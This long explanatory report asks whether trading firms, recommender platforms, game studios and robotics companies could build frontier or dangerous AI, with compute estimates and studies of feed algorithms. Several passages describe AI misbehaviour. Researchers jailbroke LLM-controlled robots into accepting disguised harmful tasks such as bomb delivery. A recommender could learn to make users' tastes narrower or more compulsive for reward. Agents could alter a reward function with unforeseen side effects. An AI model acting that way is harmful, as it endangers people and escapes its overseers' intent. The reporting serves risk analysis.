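Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, was running tens of thousands of high-end GPUs by April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). That month it agreed to spend $6 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave, including on systems built with Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin chips, and bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. In September, Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, of a second contract with the data-centre company Crusoe. It would be worth about $13 billion over five years and would cover GPU clusters for training and running AI models.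 Neither company has confirmed the deal or disclosed which chips it involves.

At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek's developers assumed for an H800, the $13 billion would pay for about 148,000 chips running continuously for five years. The real number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more to rent and some of the money will go on storage and other equipment. But each newer chip also does more work.

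Jane Street also has its own data centres. It says the newest, in Texas, holds 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks. That is 72 per rack, which matches the layout of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so if these are Blackwell chips, the site has about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s.

Other firms have large clusters. XTX Markets of London has said its research cluster has more than 25,000 GPUs, but that count may include several generations of chip, so it is a poor guide to speed. Hudson River Trading of New York also trains deep-learning models for trading.

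### How long would a frontier training run take?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs often reach about 40% of the rated speed, a little better than DeepSeek managed with V3. With n chips, a training run of C operations therefore takes

days = C / (n × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table applies this to several clusters. For the A100s, the rated speed is about 3.1 × 10^14.

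| Cluster | Run the size of V3's | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s (Fire-Flyer 2) | 31 days | 93 days | 927 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 50,000 H100s | 2 days | 6 days | 58 days |
| 148,000 H100s (Crusoe contract at $2 an hour) | 15 hours | 2 days | 20 days |

A firm with 10,000 H100s could cross the EU's threshold in a month. Crossing California's would take most of a year, which few companies would accept for a single model. A firm with 50,000 H100s could cross California's threshold in two months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Jane Street's contracts would provide enough raw computing power for a model of that class.

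The real times would be longer. One training run needs all its chips on one fast network, and Jane Street's are spread over several sites. A newcomer's methods would also be less efficient. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the international leaders for the same result. He attributed half the gap to weaker model designs and training techniques, and half to getting less out of their data. With the same handicap, a firm with 50,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to match a model that a leader had trained with 10^26 operations. That covers only the final run, and the experiments before it also need chips.

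Even after these corrections, a few trading firms have enough computing power. Whether they would use it this way is much less certain.

### Narrow models, missing skills and cheaper options

The number of chips a trading firm owns overstates how close it is to building a frontier model, because it uses most of them for other work. A model that predicts prices takes in market data and produces forecasts. However large it became, it could not explain how to grow a virus or write a cyberattack on a power company. A big cluster also doesn't usually work on one big model. An and colleagues note that researchers often need to train several models at once, and a firm that tests thousands of trading ideas could use an enormous amount of computing power without any single training run coming near 10^25 operations.

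However, the boundary between trading models and general models is not firm. News, company filings and central bank speeches move prices, and a language model can read them. Much of a quantitative researcher's job is writing and debugging code. A fund trying to automate this research would want a model that could program well and work for hours without help, which is very close to what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

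Building a frontier model from scratch takes text and people that a trading firm doesn't have. The text is easier to get. The IQuest team took most of its general data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, although cleaning it was a large job. The shortage of experts looks less serious than AI salaries might suggest. Liang told Yu that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 was mostly new graduates, doctoral students and others a few years out of university, and that nobody on it had returned from overseas. But DeepSeek worked on language models for well over a year before V3, and the leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret.

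The better reason for doubt is opportunity cost, because chips and researchers working on a general model are not improving the firm's trades. The final run itself costs little by the standards of finance. High-Flyer manages more than 70 billion yuan, about $10 billion, and its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). A 1% annual fee on that sum would pay for about 18 final runs like V3's. A trading firm can also rent a better model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the price of each answer is falling quickly. Jane Street owns a stake in Anthropic, according to Tech and Business.

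One drawback of renting a model is that the supplier receives the trading firm's questions, which may reveal what the firm is planning. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this, so a general model inside a trading firm is most likely to be a modified version of someone else's.

High-Flyer took on the expense of building a frontier model because Liang wanted to do more than improve its trading. He described DeepSeek's goal as artificial general intelligence, and was free to pursue it because the fund financed the work and no outside investor could object. Other privately owned trading firms could give a determined founder the same freedom. Whether one of them does so depends on the ambitions of a few people, which are hard to judge from the number of chips a firm has.

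### A model that nobody releases

An AI company has to show its models publicly because it needs customers and usually investors. A trading firm can pay for the work out of trading profits and needs neither, so it might build a general model for trading without ever publishing a safety report.

DeepSeek is a poor guide to whether a trading firm would release its model, since its founder, Liang, liked openness. He told Yu that releasing models was more a cultural choice than a commercial one and earned the company respect. Ubiquant's division published its model and the records of its test, and outsiders found the mistake in those records. If a firm made a similar mistake with a private model, or underestimated what the model could do, nobody outside the firm could correct it.

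Large purchases of computing power leave evidence. According to The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*, Crusoe was seeking a loan backed by its Jane Street contracts before the $13 billion deal became public, so lenders presumably knew about it first. But the size of a contract doesn't show what a firm is training. Max Hjelm, who runs revenue at CoreWeave, has said that Jane Street operates like a frontier laboratory and keeps increasing the scale of its models. However, CoreWeave sells computing power to Jane Street, and his remark would fit a very large price-prediction model as well as a language model.

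If a trading firm developed a dangerous capability, it would most plausibly be in cyber operations. Ubiquant's coding model and the automated researcher that a fund might want both depend on skill with software, and the same skill helps in finding and exploiting flaws. The firm might not test for this, since it would judge the model by its trading results. Financial regulators would have little reason to ask whether a trading algorithm could break into another company's network, because they supervise these algorithms mainly for their effects on markets.

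## Could a recommender platform build a system that manipulates people or rivals a frontier model?

In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a general-purpose model that took about 10^25 operations to train, roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A platform company can therefore get close to the frontier. Recommenders, the systems that choose what people see in a feed, pose a separate risk. Experiments show they can shift political opinions slightly, but nobody has shown one manipulating people on a scale that would count as a dangerous capability.

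### How a recommender predicts the next action

A recommender chooses which few posts, videos or products, out of many thousands, to show a person next. Older systems depend on thousands of statistics that engineers design by hand, such as how often a person clicks on posts about football. Newer "generative" recommenders learn directly from the record of what each person did, much as a language model learns from text.

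Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe how Meta built one, called HSTU. It turns a user's history into a sequence:

x₀, a₀, x₁, a₁, …, xₙ, aₙ

Each x is an item, such as a video, and each a is what the user did with it. To judge a new video, the system puts it at the end of the sequence, and the model estimates the probability of each possible action, such as liking the video, watching it to the end or commenting on it. The system ranks the candidate videos by these predictions. Once the user responds, the system adds the real action to the record and trains the model on it, so training never finishes.

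The platform's ranking depends on the value it assigns to each type of engagement. Suppose it gives one point for a finished video and five for a comment. If a user has a 60% chance of finishing video A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, A is worth 0.65 points. If the chances for video B are 40% and 8%, B is worth 0.8 points. The platform shows B first, although the user is more likely to finish A. This scoring can favour videos that provoke arguments even if nobody at the company wants more arguments.

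Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, combines prediction with reinforcement learning in its OneRec system, rewarding it for recommendations that work well. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the company's two main apps and raised the time people spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version whose reward includes feedback from real users. Its designers also linked how long people watch a video to their long-term satisfaction.

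A recommender trained to maximise reward over weeks or months could learn to make a user's tastes narrower or more compulsive, because that user would then bring more reward later. This could happen without any engineer intending it. A model that only predicts the next action is not rewarded for changing the user in this way. To check whether a deployed system does so, a researcher would need its reward function and long records of individual users, which platforms rarely share.

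### How large recommenders have become

The largest HSTU model had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Nearly all of them were in a look-up table that stores a list of numbers for each item. The network that processes the user's history had fewer than 200 million.

Training compute is a better measure. Zhai and colleagues report that a year of training HSTU took about as much compute as training GPT-3 or Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and the largest Llama 2 about 8 × 10^23, so HSTU's training compute was less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. In live tests, HSTU raised the main measure of engagement by 12.4% over the system it replaced. Its predictions also kept improving as compute grew a thousandfold, while older designs levelled off. These results gave platforms a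 commercial reason to keep building larger recommenders.

Meta has built such a system. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to HSTU that takes 16,000 of a user's past actions as input. Meta trained it on several hundred H100 chips. It serves billions of people and raised consumption and engagement by 4% to 8%.

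Meta's advertising model, GEM, is larger. Meta (2025) called it the biggest foundation model for recommendation in the industry. Meta (2026) reported that by August 2026 GEM was training on several thousand of the newest chips at 20% to 25% of their rated speed, and that its training compute had grown fourfold in a year. If "several thousand" means 4,000 and the chips are Nvidia Blackwells, GEM uses about 2 × 10^23 operations a day. At that rate it would pass the 10^25 threshold in less than two months. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but a year of training would probably still exceed the threshold.

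The published Chinese systems look smaller than Meta's. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance tested a version with 15 billion parameters and deployed one with 7 billion. On ByteDance's shopping service, the new design increased orders by 1.66%. Kuaishou scaled OneRec-V2 to 8 billion parameters. Parameter counts are a poor way to compare these systems with Meta's, because so much of Meta's 1.5 trillion total is the look-up table.

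Making a recommender larger does not turn it into a chatbot, any more than it would a price-prediction model, and for the same reason a recommender may fall outside laws on general-purpose models. Any danger would have to come from its influence on its users.

### Does ranking change what people think?

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Researchers working with Meta gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left a control group on the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. However, Bocconi University's summary of later research notes that turning off the algorithm had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

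That later research, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), took place on X in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in both directions.

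Switching on X's feed algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right. People who switched from the chronological feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on it to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, according to an extract from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

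The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, attributes the difference to the accounts people follow. Users kept following accounts they had picked up while the algorithm was on, so its influence continued after it was turned off. This may also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, where most people had used algorithmic feeds for years before the experiment. But X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 had different algorithms, users and owners, and Facebook's ranking may have had little effect on opinion.

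Both studies compared a platform's whole algorithm with no algorithm. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a more precise test. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, a browser extension reordered the posts that volunteers saw on X. One group saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and another saw more. Each had its own control group. The researchers then asked the volunteers to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100.

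People who saw less hostility became 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes to roughly three years of the long-term growth in partisan dislike in the United States. Two degrees out of a hundred is still a small change. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimates. The two results are more convincing together because they go in opposite directions, as expected.

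Ranking can therefore change political opinions and feelings within weeks, but neither experiment on X found anything close to control over what people believe. For example, the University of St.Gallen reports no effect on which party people identified with. All these results are based on survey answers, not votes.

The experiments also tested fairly crude changes. The browser extension applied the same rule to everyone in a group. X's algorithm personalises the feed, but it is unclear from the study whether the shift to the right came from optimising for engagement or from deliberate choices by the company. Nobody trained a recommender to move a particular person towards a particular belief and let it learn from its failures. A university would struggle to get ethical approval for such an experiment, but a platform could run one privately.

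### From engagement to persuasion

A recommender already has much of what a persuasion system would need. It can reach billions of people, try different content on each of them and learn from the results. But it has no direct measure of what users believe, only their clicks and viewing times. OneRec-V2 uses viewing time as a proxy for satisfaction, which also can't be observed directly. A platform that wanted to change votes could survey a small sample of users, train a model to predict everyone else's opinions from their behaviour and include that prediction in the recommender's reward.

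That would take far less work than building the recommender, so the main protection at present is that platforms are paid for attention and sales. That incentive wouldn't stop an owner with political aims or a government that controlled a platform. Persuasion might also be much harder to learn than engagement. A person can give hundreds of signals of interest in a day but may change their mind about a political party once in ten years, so the model would have very little to learn from.

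Automation could also weaken human control over what a recommender optimises for. *TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, reports that AI agents now propose, screen and test improvements to a large production system, including changes to its reward function. An agent seeking higher engagement could adopt a reward function with side effects on users that no engineer had considered. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks of this general kind.

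### Meituan's LongCat

Chatbots use a different kind of model from recommenders, and several platform companies have built such models from scratch. Meituan, which delivers food and sells hotel rooms and other local services, has gone furthest. Ding and colleagues also list it among the companies that have developed recommenders similar to HSTU.

Meituan's first large language model, LongCat-Flash, came out in September 2025. It had 560 billion parameters and used about 27 billion of them for each token, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). LongCat-2.0 followed on 30 June 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. TechRadar reports that the company trained it on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, with no Nvidia hardware.

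The model's page, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives more than 35 trillion tokens of training data. By the 6ND rule:

C ≈ 6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

That is just above the EU's threshold. However, *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, a report by 王 in the Chinese financial press, gives 30 trillion tokens, which would put the model just below it, at 8.6 × 10^24. An outsider can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on, because the 6ND rule is too rough. Either figure puts the model at about a tenth of California's threshold.

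| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

Meituan published these scores and measured LongCat-2.0's results itself. If the scores are accurate, LongCat-2.0 was about as good at programming as the Google and OpenAI models in the comparison but well behind Anthropic's, and it was weaker than all three at science.

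Its popularity is some evidence that the scores are fair. In late April Meituan had anonymously released a preview version on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. By the end of June the preview was among the three most used models there, according to *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型* (魏, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. Among people using OpenRouter with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only Claude Opus 4.8 was more popular. A model can thus become widely used before most of its users know who made it.

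Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026. It is the same size as its predecessor but can also interpret images. In the company's tests, it ranked between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (秦, 2026, *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*). Anthropic has since moved further ahead with Fable 5.2, but the gap is small for a company that makes its money from meal orders and hotel bookings.

Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive, told investors in August that the company would not become a "token factory" and that its models would support its main business. A strong programming model can cut the cost of writing Meituan's software and run assistants for the restaurants and shops on its platform. Other large platforms have the same needs, so they could have a reason to train such models even without selling access to them.

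LongCat-2.0's page gives no results from tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It tells developers to assess safety themselves before using the model in sensitive settings. Because the model is open-weight, Meituan can no longer withdraw any dangerous ability it may have.

### Small models from Weibo and Xiaohongshu

Weibo, a Chinese social network, spent much less on VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that it released in November 2025. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that the later stages of training took 3,900 H800 GPU hours and cost $7,800. The model scored 74.4 on AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters whose comparable training stages cost $535,000, scored 74.6.

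At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, 3,900 chip hours come to about 5 × 10^21 operations, or one two-thousandth of the EU's threshold. This excludes the training of the small open-weight model that Weibo started from.

A larger version followed on 15 June 2026, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built it on a 3-billion-parameter programming model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They first trained it on many different solutions to each problem, written by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning, giving most weight to problems it solved about half the time, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves.

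VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has more than 200 times as many parameters. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 first attempts at programming-contest problems, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. Few programmers would conclude from this that it is more useful than Opus 4.6, because contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike real software work. On GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of knowledge, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9.

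Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can be compressed into a small model but that knowledge needs many parameters. If they are right, a small model would more plausibly help with cyberattacks, where a program can check whether an attack worked, than with biological weapons, which require extensive specialist knowledge. However, the evidence so far covers puzzles, and finding a flaw in large software also requires knowing how that software works.

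Xiaohongshu, the Chinese lifestyle app also known as RedNote, trained its own model from scratch. Its dots.llm1, released in June 2025, has 142 billion parameters, uses 14 billion for each token and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Xiaohongshu described its performance as comparable to that of Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model from the previous year, so it was competent but some way behind the frontier.

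### Unlisted companies and unexamined recommenders

The evidence that a platform company can build a near-frontier model is much stronger than the evidence that its recommender can manipulate people dangerously. Anyone can download LongCat-2.0 and test it. The evidence for dangerous manipulation consists of small measured effects and an argument about what a differently trained recommender might do. The argument is reasonable, but no published experiment has tested it.

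The two risks also escape attention in different ways. Meituan is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum and did not sign the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute did not grade it in 2026. Evaluators could still assess LongCat with the usual chatbot tests.

Meta is on most lists of frontier developers, and ByteDance is well known for its language models, although the main lists omit it. This attention does little to get their recommenders evaluated. Evaluators usually ask a model questions or give it tasks, and Meta's GEM can't answer questions. To find out whether it manipulates people, an evaluator would have to follow the people who see its recommendations, preferably for months and with a control group. Only the platform can easily arrange that, as Meta agreed to do for the 2020 election studies.

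## Could a game studio or a robotics company build an agent that acts dangerously in the world?

Game studios and robotics companies train agents that observe a scene and choose actions in it. Some of these agents now control physical machines, so they could do harm directly, whereas a recommender can do harm only by influencing its users. In 2026 a New York start-up showed a model trained on video games steering a four-legged robot around an office after further training on eight minutes of real-world data. The best-supported danger involves drones, because an agent trained cheaply in simulation has already beaten champion human pilots in races. Agents' ability to make and follow long plans comes mostly from language models that other companies built.

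### How an agent learns to act

Game and robot agents learn in much the same way. The developer first collects demonstrations. In a game, a demonstration is a recording of the screen and the player's key presses. In robotics, a person usually steers the robot by remote control while a computer records its camera images and joint movements.

The agent then learns to imitate the person. If oₜ is the image at moment t and aₜ is the person's action, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

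L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here π_θ is the agent's policy, the probability it assigns to each possible action given everything it has seen so far. L falls as the agent assigns more probability to the action the person took. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way.

Most game videos online show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. A developer can train a second model to guess the keypresses, as OpenAI did in 2022. The company recorded about 2,000 hours of Minecraft play with the keypresses included, trained a model on those recordings and used it to label 70,000 hours of ordinary video. The guesses contain errors, so recordings of the real keypresses are valuable.

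A small mistake can put an agent trained by imitation in a situation that its demonstrators never met, where it is likely to make another mistake. Reinforcement learning helps because the agent makes its own mistakes in practice and learns to recover from them. Practising on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so developers prefer simulators.

Engineers used to write the physics of a simulator by hand. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. It predicts the next image from the earlier ones and the agent's latest action:

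p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

The agent acts, the world model generates the next image, and the agent acts again. This can go on for millions of steps without a robot.

The last step is to transfer the agent to a physical machine. The machine's motors and cameras, and the floors it moves across, never quite match the simulation. Developers often vary friction, lighting and delays at random during practice so that the agent can't rely on any one setting. They then train it a little more on data from the real machine. Transfer can still fail if the agent has learned to exploit an error in the simulator, such as a wall it can sometimes pass through.

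### Agents and world models trained on games

General Intuition, the start-up with the four-legged robot, gets demonstrations from an unusual source, its sister company Medal, which runs a service where players share clips of their games. The clips record exactly which button a player pressed and when, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). OpenAI once bid $500 million for the data, but the company turned it down, according to Dina (2026) in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*. By September 2026, Medal was on course to receive three billion clips a year. Investors including the hedge fund Point72 valued General Intuition at $6.2 billion that month, Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*.

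i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI* describes the robot test. One model both played a game like Fortnite and controlled the robot. The eight minutes of real-world data came from the street, so the office was new to it. Silicon Canals adds that the robot had only a front camera and that people walked through the room during the test. It occasionally bumped into chair legs. This shows that something learned from games carries over to a real machine, but exploring an office is an easy task, since a robot with no destination can't go to the wrong place.

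The company also trains world models. Its public example, MIRA, simulates four-player matches of Rocket League, a car-football game, at 20 frames a second. It learned the game from 10,000 hours of matches between automated players.

Kunlun, a Chinese internet company that started in online games, has published three generations of world model through its AI division, Skywork. The first, *Matrix-Game*, had more than 17 billion parameters and was trained on Minecraft footage, including over 1,000 hours of clips with recorded key presses. The second had only 1.8 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Matrix-Game 2.0 provides an open source option to Deepmind's Genie 3* reports that this version was trained on about 1,200 hours of footage from Grand Theft Auto V and the Unreal game engine, and could generate 25 frames a second. Skywork AI's *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) adds a longer memory. Publishing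 a world model gives other developers a free place to train agents, though the model can't do anything dangerous on its own.

The most capable game agent with published weights is probably Lumine 2, from December 2026. It sees only the screen and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. Zou (2026) reports in *Lumine 2* that the agent learned from more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games and finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. It also finished the story of that game's expansion, which it had never seen in training, and made progress in several games that were new to it. The expansion was an easier test than the new games because it has the same controls and rules as the main game. The agent and the game run together on a single high-end gaming card.

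### Game companies with general-purpose models

Two companies with roots in games have built models that write and reason, by quite different routes.

NC AI belongs to NCSoft, the South Korean studio behind the Lineage games. It led one of the teams in a government programme to develop a national AI model, and released VAETKI in January 2026. NC AI's *VAETKI 모델 소개*, the page that accompanies the model, gives 112 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token, and 9.8 trillion tokens of training data. By the 6ND rule:

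C ≈ 6 × (1.01 × 10^10) × (9.8 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

This is about 6% of the EU's threshold. The team used 1,016 H100s, which could do the work in about 17 days at 40% of their rated speed. Nearly all the text came from public datasets, so a game studio doesn't need a special source of data to train a chatbot.

VAETKI was well behind the frontier. It scored 53.2 on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 73.1 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model of similar size. Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Unveils Industry-Specific Multimodal Foundation Model 'Vaetki'* reports that VAETKI did "101% better" than OpenAI's model on three Korean tests, which would mean twice as well. But NC AI's page gives averages of 60.5 and 60.3, so the phrase probably should have been "101% as well".

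On 15 January the government eliminated the NC AI team and a team led by Naver Cloud after the first round, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and user feedback for 25, Asia Business Daily reports. NC AI's chief executive mentioned a shortage of chips. The company has since moved into robots, shipbuilding and defence, according to 남 (2026) in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*.

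MiroMind took the cheaper route of modifying another developer's model. It belongs to Shanda, an investment group whose founder made his fortune in online games. In November 2025, MiroMind released MiroThinker, a research agent that can make up to 600 searches and other tool calls on a single task. The largest version has 72 billion parameters and is built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It scored 47.1% on BrowseComp, far below the score Meituan's LongCat-2.0 reached seven months later.

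### What robot models can do

Most leading robot models are vision-language-action models. To build one, a developer takes a language model that can interpret images and trains it further on robot demonstrations until it produces movements as well as words. The language model supplies general knowledge, such as what a dirty plate looks like and where it belongs.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Robot data | Source of the language model |
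|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | a university-led team | 7 billion | 970,000 demonstrations | Meta's Llama 2 |
| π0 (2024) | Physical Intelligence | 3.3 billion | more than 10,000 hours | Google's PaliGemma |
| Helix (2025) | Figure | 7 billion, plus 80 million for fast movements | about 500 hours | an open-weight model |
| GEN-0 (2025) | Generalist | more than 10 billion | 270,000 hours | not disclosed |

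These figures come from the developers. The companies' newest models may well be larger, and investors are funding growth. Generalist, for example, raised $400 million in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, entered the field in February 2026 with an open-weight model of 4.7 billion parameters.

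There is less evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks than about model size. OpenVLA's developers tested it in 170 trials on one type of robot arm, many involving objects, positions or instructions absent from its training data. It succeeded in about 71% of them, against 51% for a Google model with eight times as many parameters. That rate is impressive for a research robot but far too low for a robot that handles knives near children. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, its next model, in homes that were not in the training data. The robot put away dishes and made beds, but it still made mistakes in both planning and movement.

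### The compute behind robot models

The OpenVLA paper reports the chip hours used in training, a figure few companies publish. Training took 64 A100s two weeks, or 21,500 chip hours. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that is about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Meta had already used about 8 × 10^22 operations to train the Llama 2 model that OpenVLA started from, so it had done most of the computing before the robot team began.

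Estimating GEN-0's compute requires more guesswork. This estimate assumes that the model has 10 billion parameters and trains once on all 270,000 hours, at ten images a second and 256 tokens an image, a common number for models of this kind. The total is about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the 6ND rule gives 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Three cameras instead of one would triple that.

| Model | Type | Training compute (operations) | Share of the EU's threshold |
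|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | robot control | 10^22 | 0.1% |
| GEN-0 | robot control | 1.5 to 4.5 × 10^23 (rough guess) | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| VAETKI | language | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6% |
| LongCat-2.0 | language | 10^25 | 100% |

Game-trained agents may also stay small for a while. Pim de Witte, who runs General Intuition, told GamesBeat that the company's models need a tenth to a hundredth as much data as the largest language models (*General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*). However, most of the company's June funding was for computing power from CoreWeave. Video is plentiful, and a company that trained a large model on billions of clips could eventually reach the thresholds.

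### Injuries, hijacked robots and whole fleets

A household or factory robot can injure the people around it, and machinery and product safety law already covers much of that risk. Mass harm would require many robots to fail or attack together. This could happen if thousands of machines ran the same model and the developer sent them all a faulty update, or if an attacker took control of the fleet.

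Parts of this have been demonstrated. In September 2025 two researchers published a flaw in robots made by Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, that let an attacker take full control of a robot over Bluetooth. The hijacked robot could then infect others within range. The flaw was in ordinary software, so a robot with no AI could have had it. AI makes such a hijacking worse, because a robot that can open doors and handle tools is more useful to an attacker than one that can only walk.

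Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania showed a different weakness in 2024. They disguised harmful requests so that robots run by language models would accept them, and succeeded every time with three systems. The tasks included delivering a bomb, though the team used no explosives. One of the robots was a Unitree dog connected to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Unitree supplied only the hardware, while the language model interpreted the request and failed to refuse it.

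No public experiment has shown a fleet of general-purpose robots doing serious harm. The danger is inferred from flaws in single robots and small groups, and it depends on how many capable robots people buy.

### Drones and weapons

The evidence is stronger for drones. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich built Swift, an agent that raced small drones against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which the team corrected with data from a few real flights. Training took 50 minutes on a desktop computer with one gaming graphics card and used at most about 10^17 operations. The EU's threshold is a hundred million times higher.

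Swift flew around a course it had practised in simulation, and a battlefield has no fixed course to practise on. A weapon also has to find a target and identify it correctly, often while the enemy jams its radio. But controlling the drone takes almost no compute.

Military developers are working on the rest with better data than any game studio has. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war to train models for drones. This is 50 times as much as Lumine 2's training data and shows real targets, so an army has little need for an agent trained on Fortnite.

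A games company that wants to move into weapons work can still do so easily. In May 2026 NC AI and the arms manufacturer Hyundai Rotem won a project from South Korea's defence research agency. They will build a battlefield simulator and modular robots, and NC AI will develop the world model, according to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026). In March NC AI had unveiled a small world model that came close to the success rates of Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 tasks, using about a quarter of the chips that the best models need. According to its page, NC AI's language model VAETKI is not designed for military use, but the company named defence as a target market when it released the model. The two statements are compatible if the military work uses other models, but they show that a usage notice reveals little about a company's plans.

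General Intuition has tested its model on drones, i-SCOOP reports, and de Witte has ruled out work on lethal weapons. He says the model works with anything a person can steer with a game controller, which includes many military drones. The company sells access to other businesses, so keeping his promise will depend on knowing how customers use the model. One of its investors, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, founded Perennial Autonomy, a military start-up that The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls a key player in bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. There is no sign that the two companies share technology.

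Small armed groups could gain more than armies from downloading open-weight agents, because they have no footage or engineers of their own. Lumine 2 would be awkward to use because the gaming card it runs on can draw more than 500 watts, more than a small drone can supply, so the model would have to steer by radio from the ground. A group would also need drones and explosives, which cost money and attract attention, whereas a cyberattack would face none of these obstacles.

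### Where the planning comes from

An agent that could pursue a goal for days in the real world while people tried to stop it would be dangerous in a more general way. Finishing a 23-hour game is only limited evidence of that ability, because game designers make sure that players can finish the story. They mark the next destination on the map, and a player who dies can start again from a recent point. Zou reports that Lumine 2's repeated failures now come mainly from its memory and its difficulty in learning from what has just happened, rather than from basic control. It remembers the last 24 seconds in detail and the few minutes before that more coarsely.

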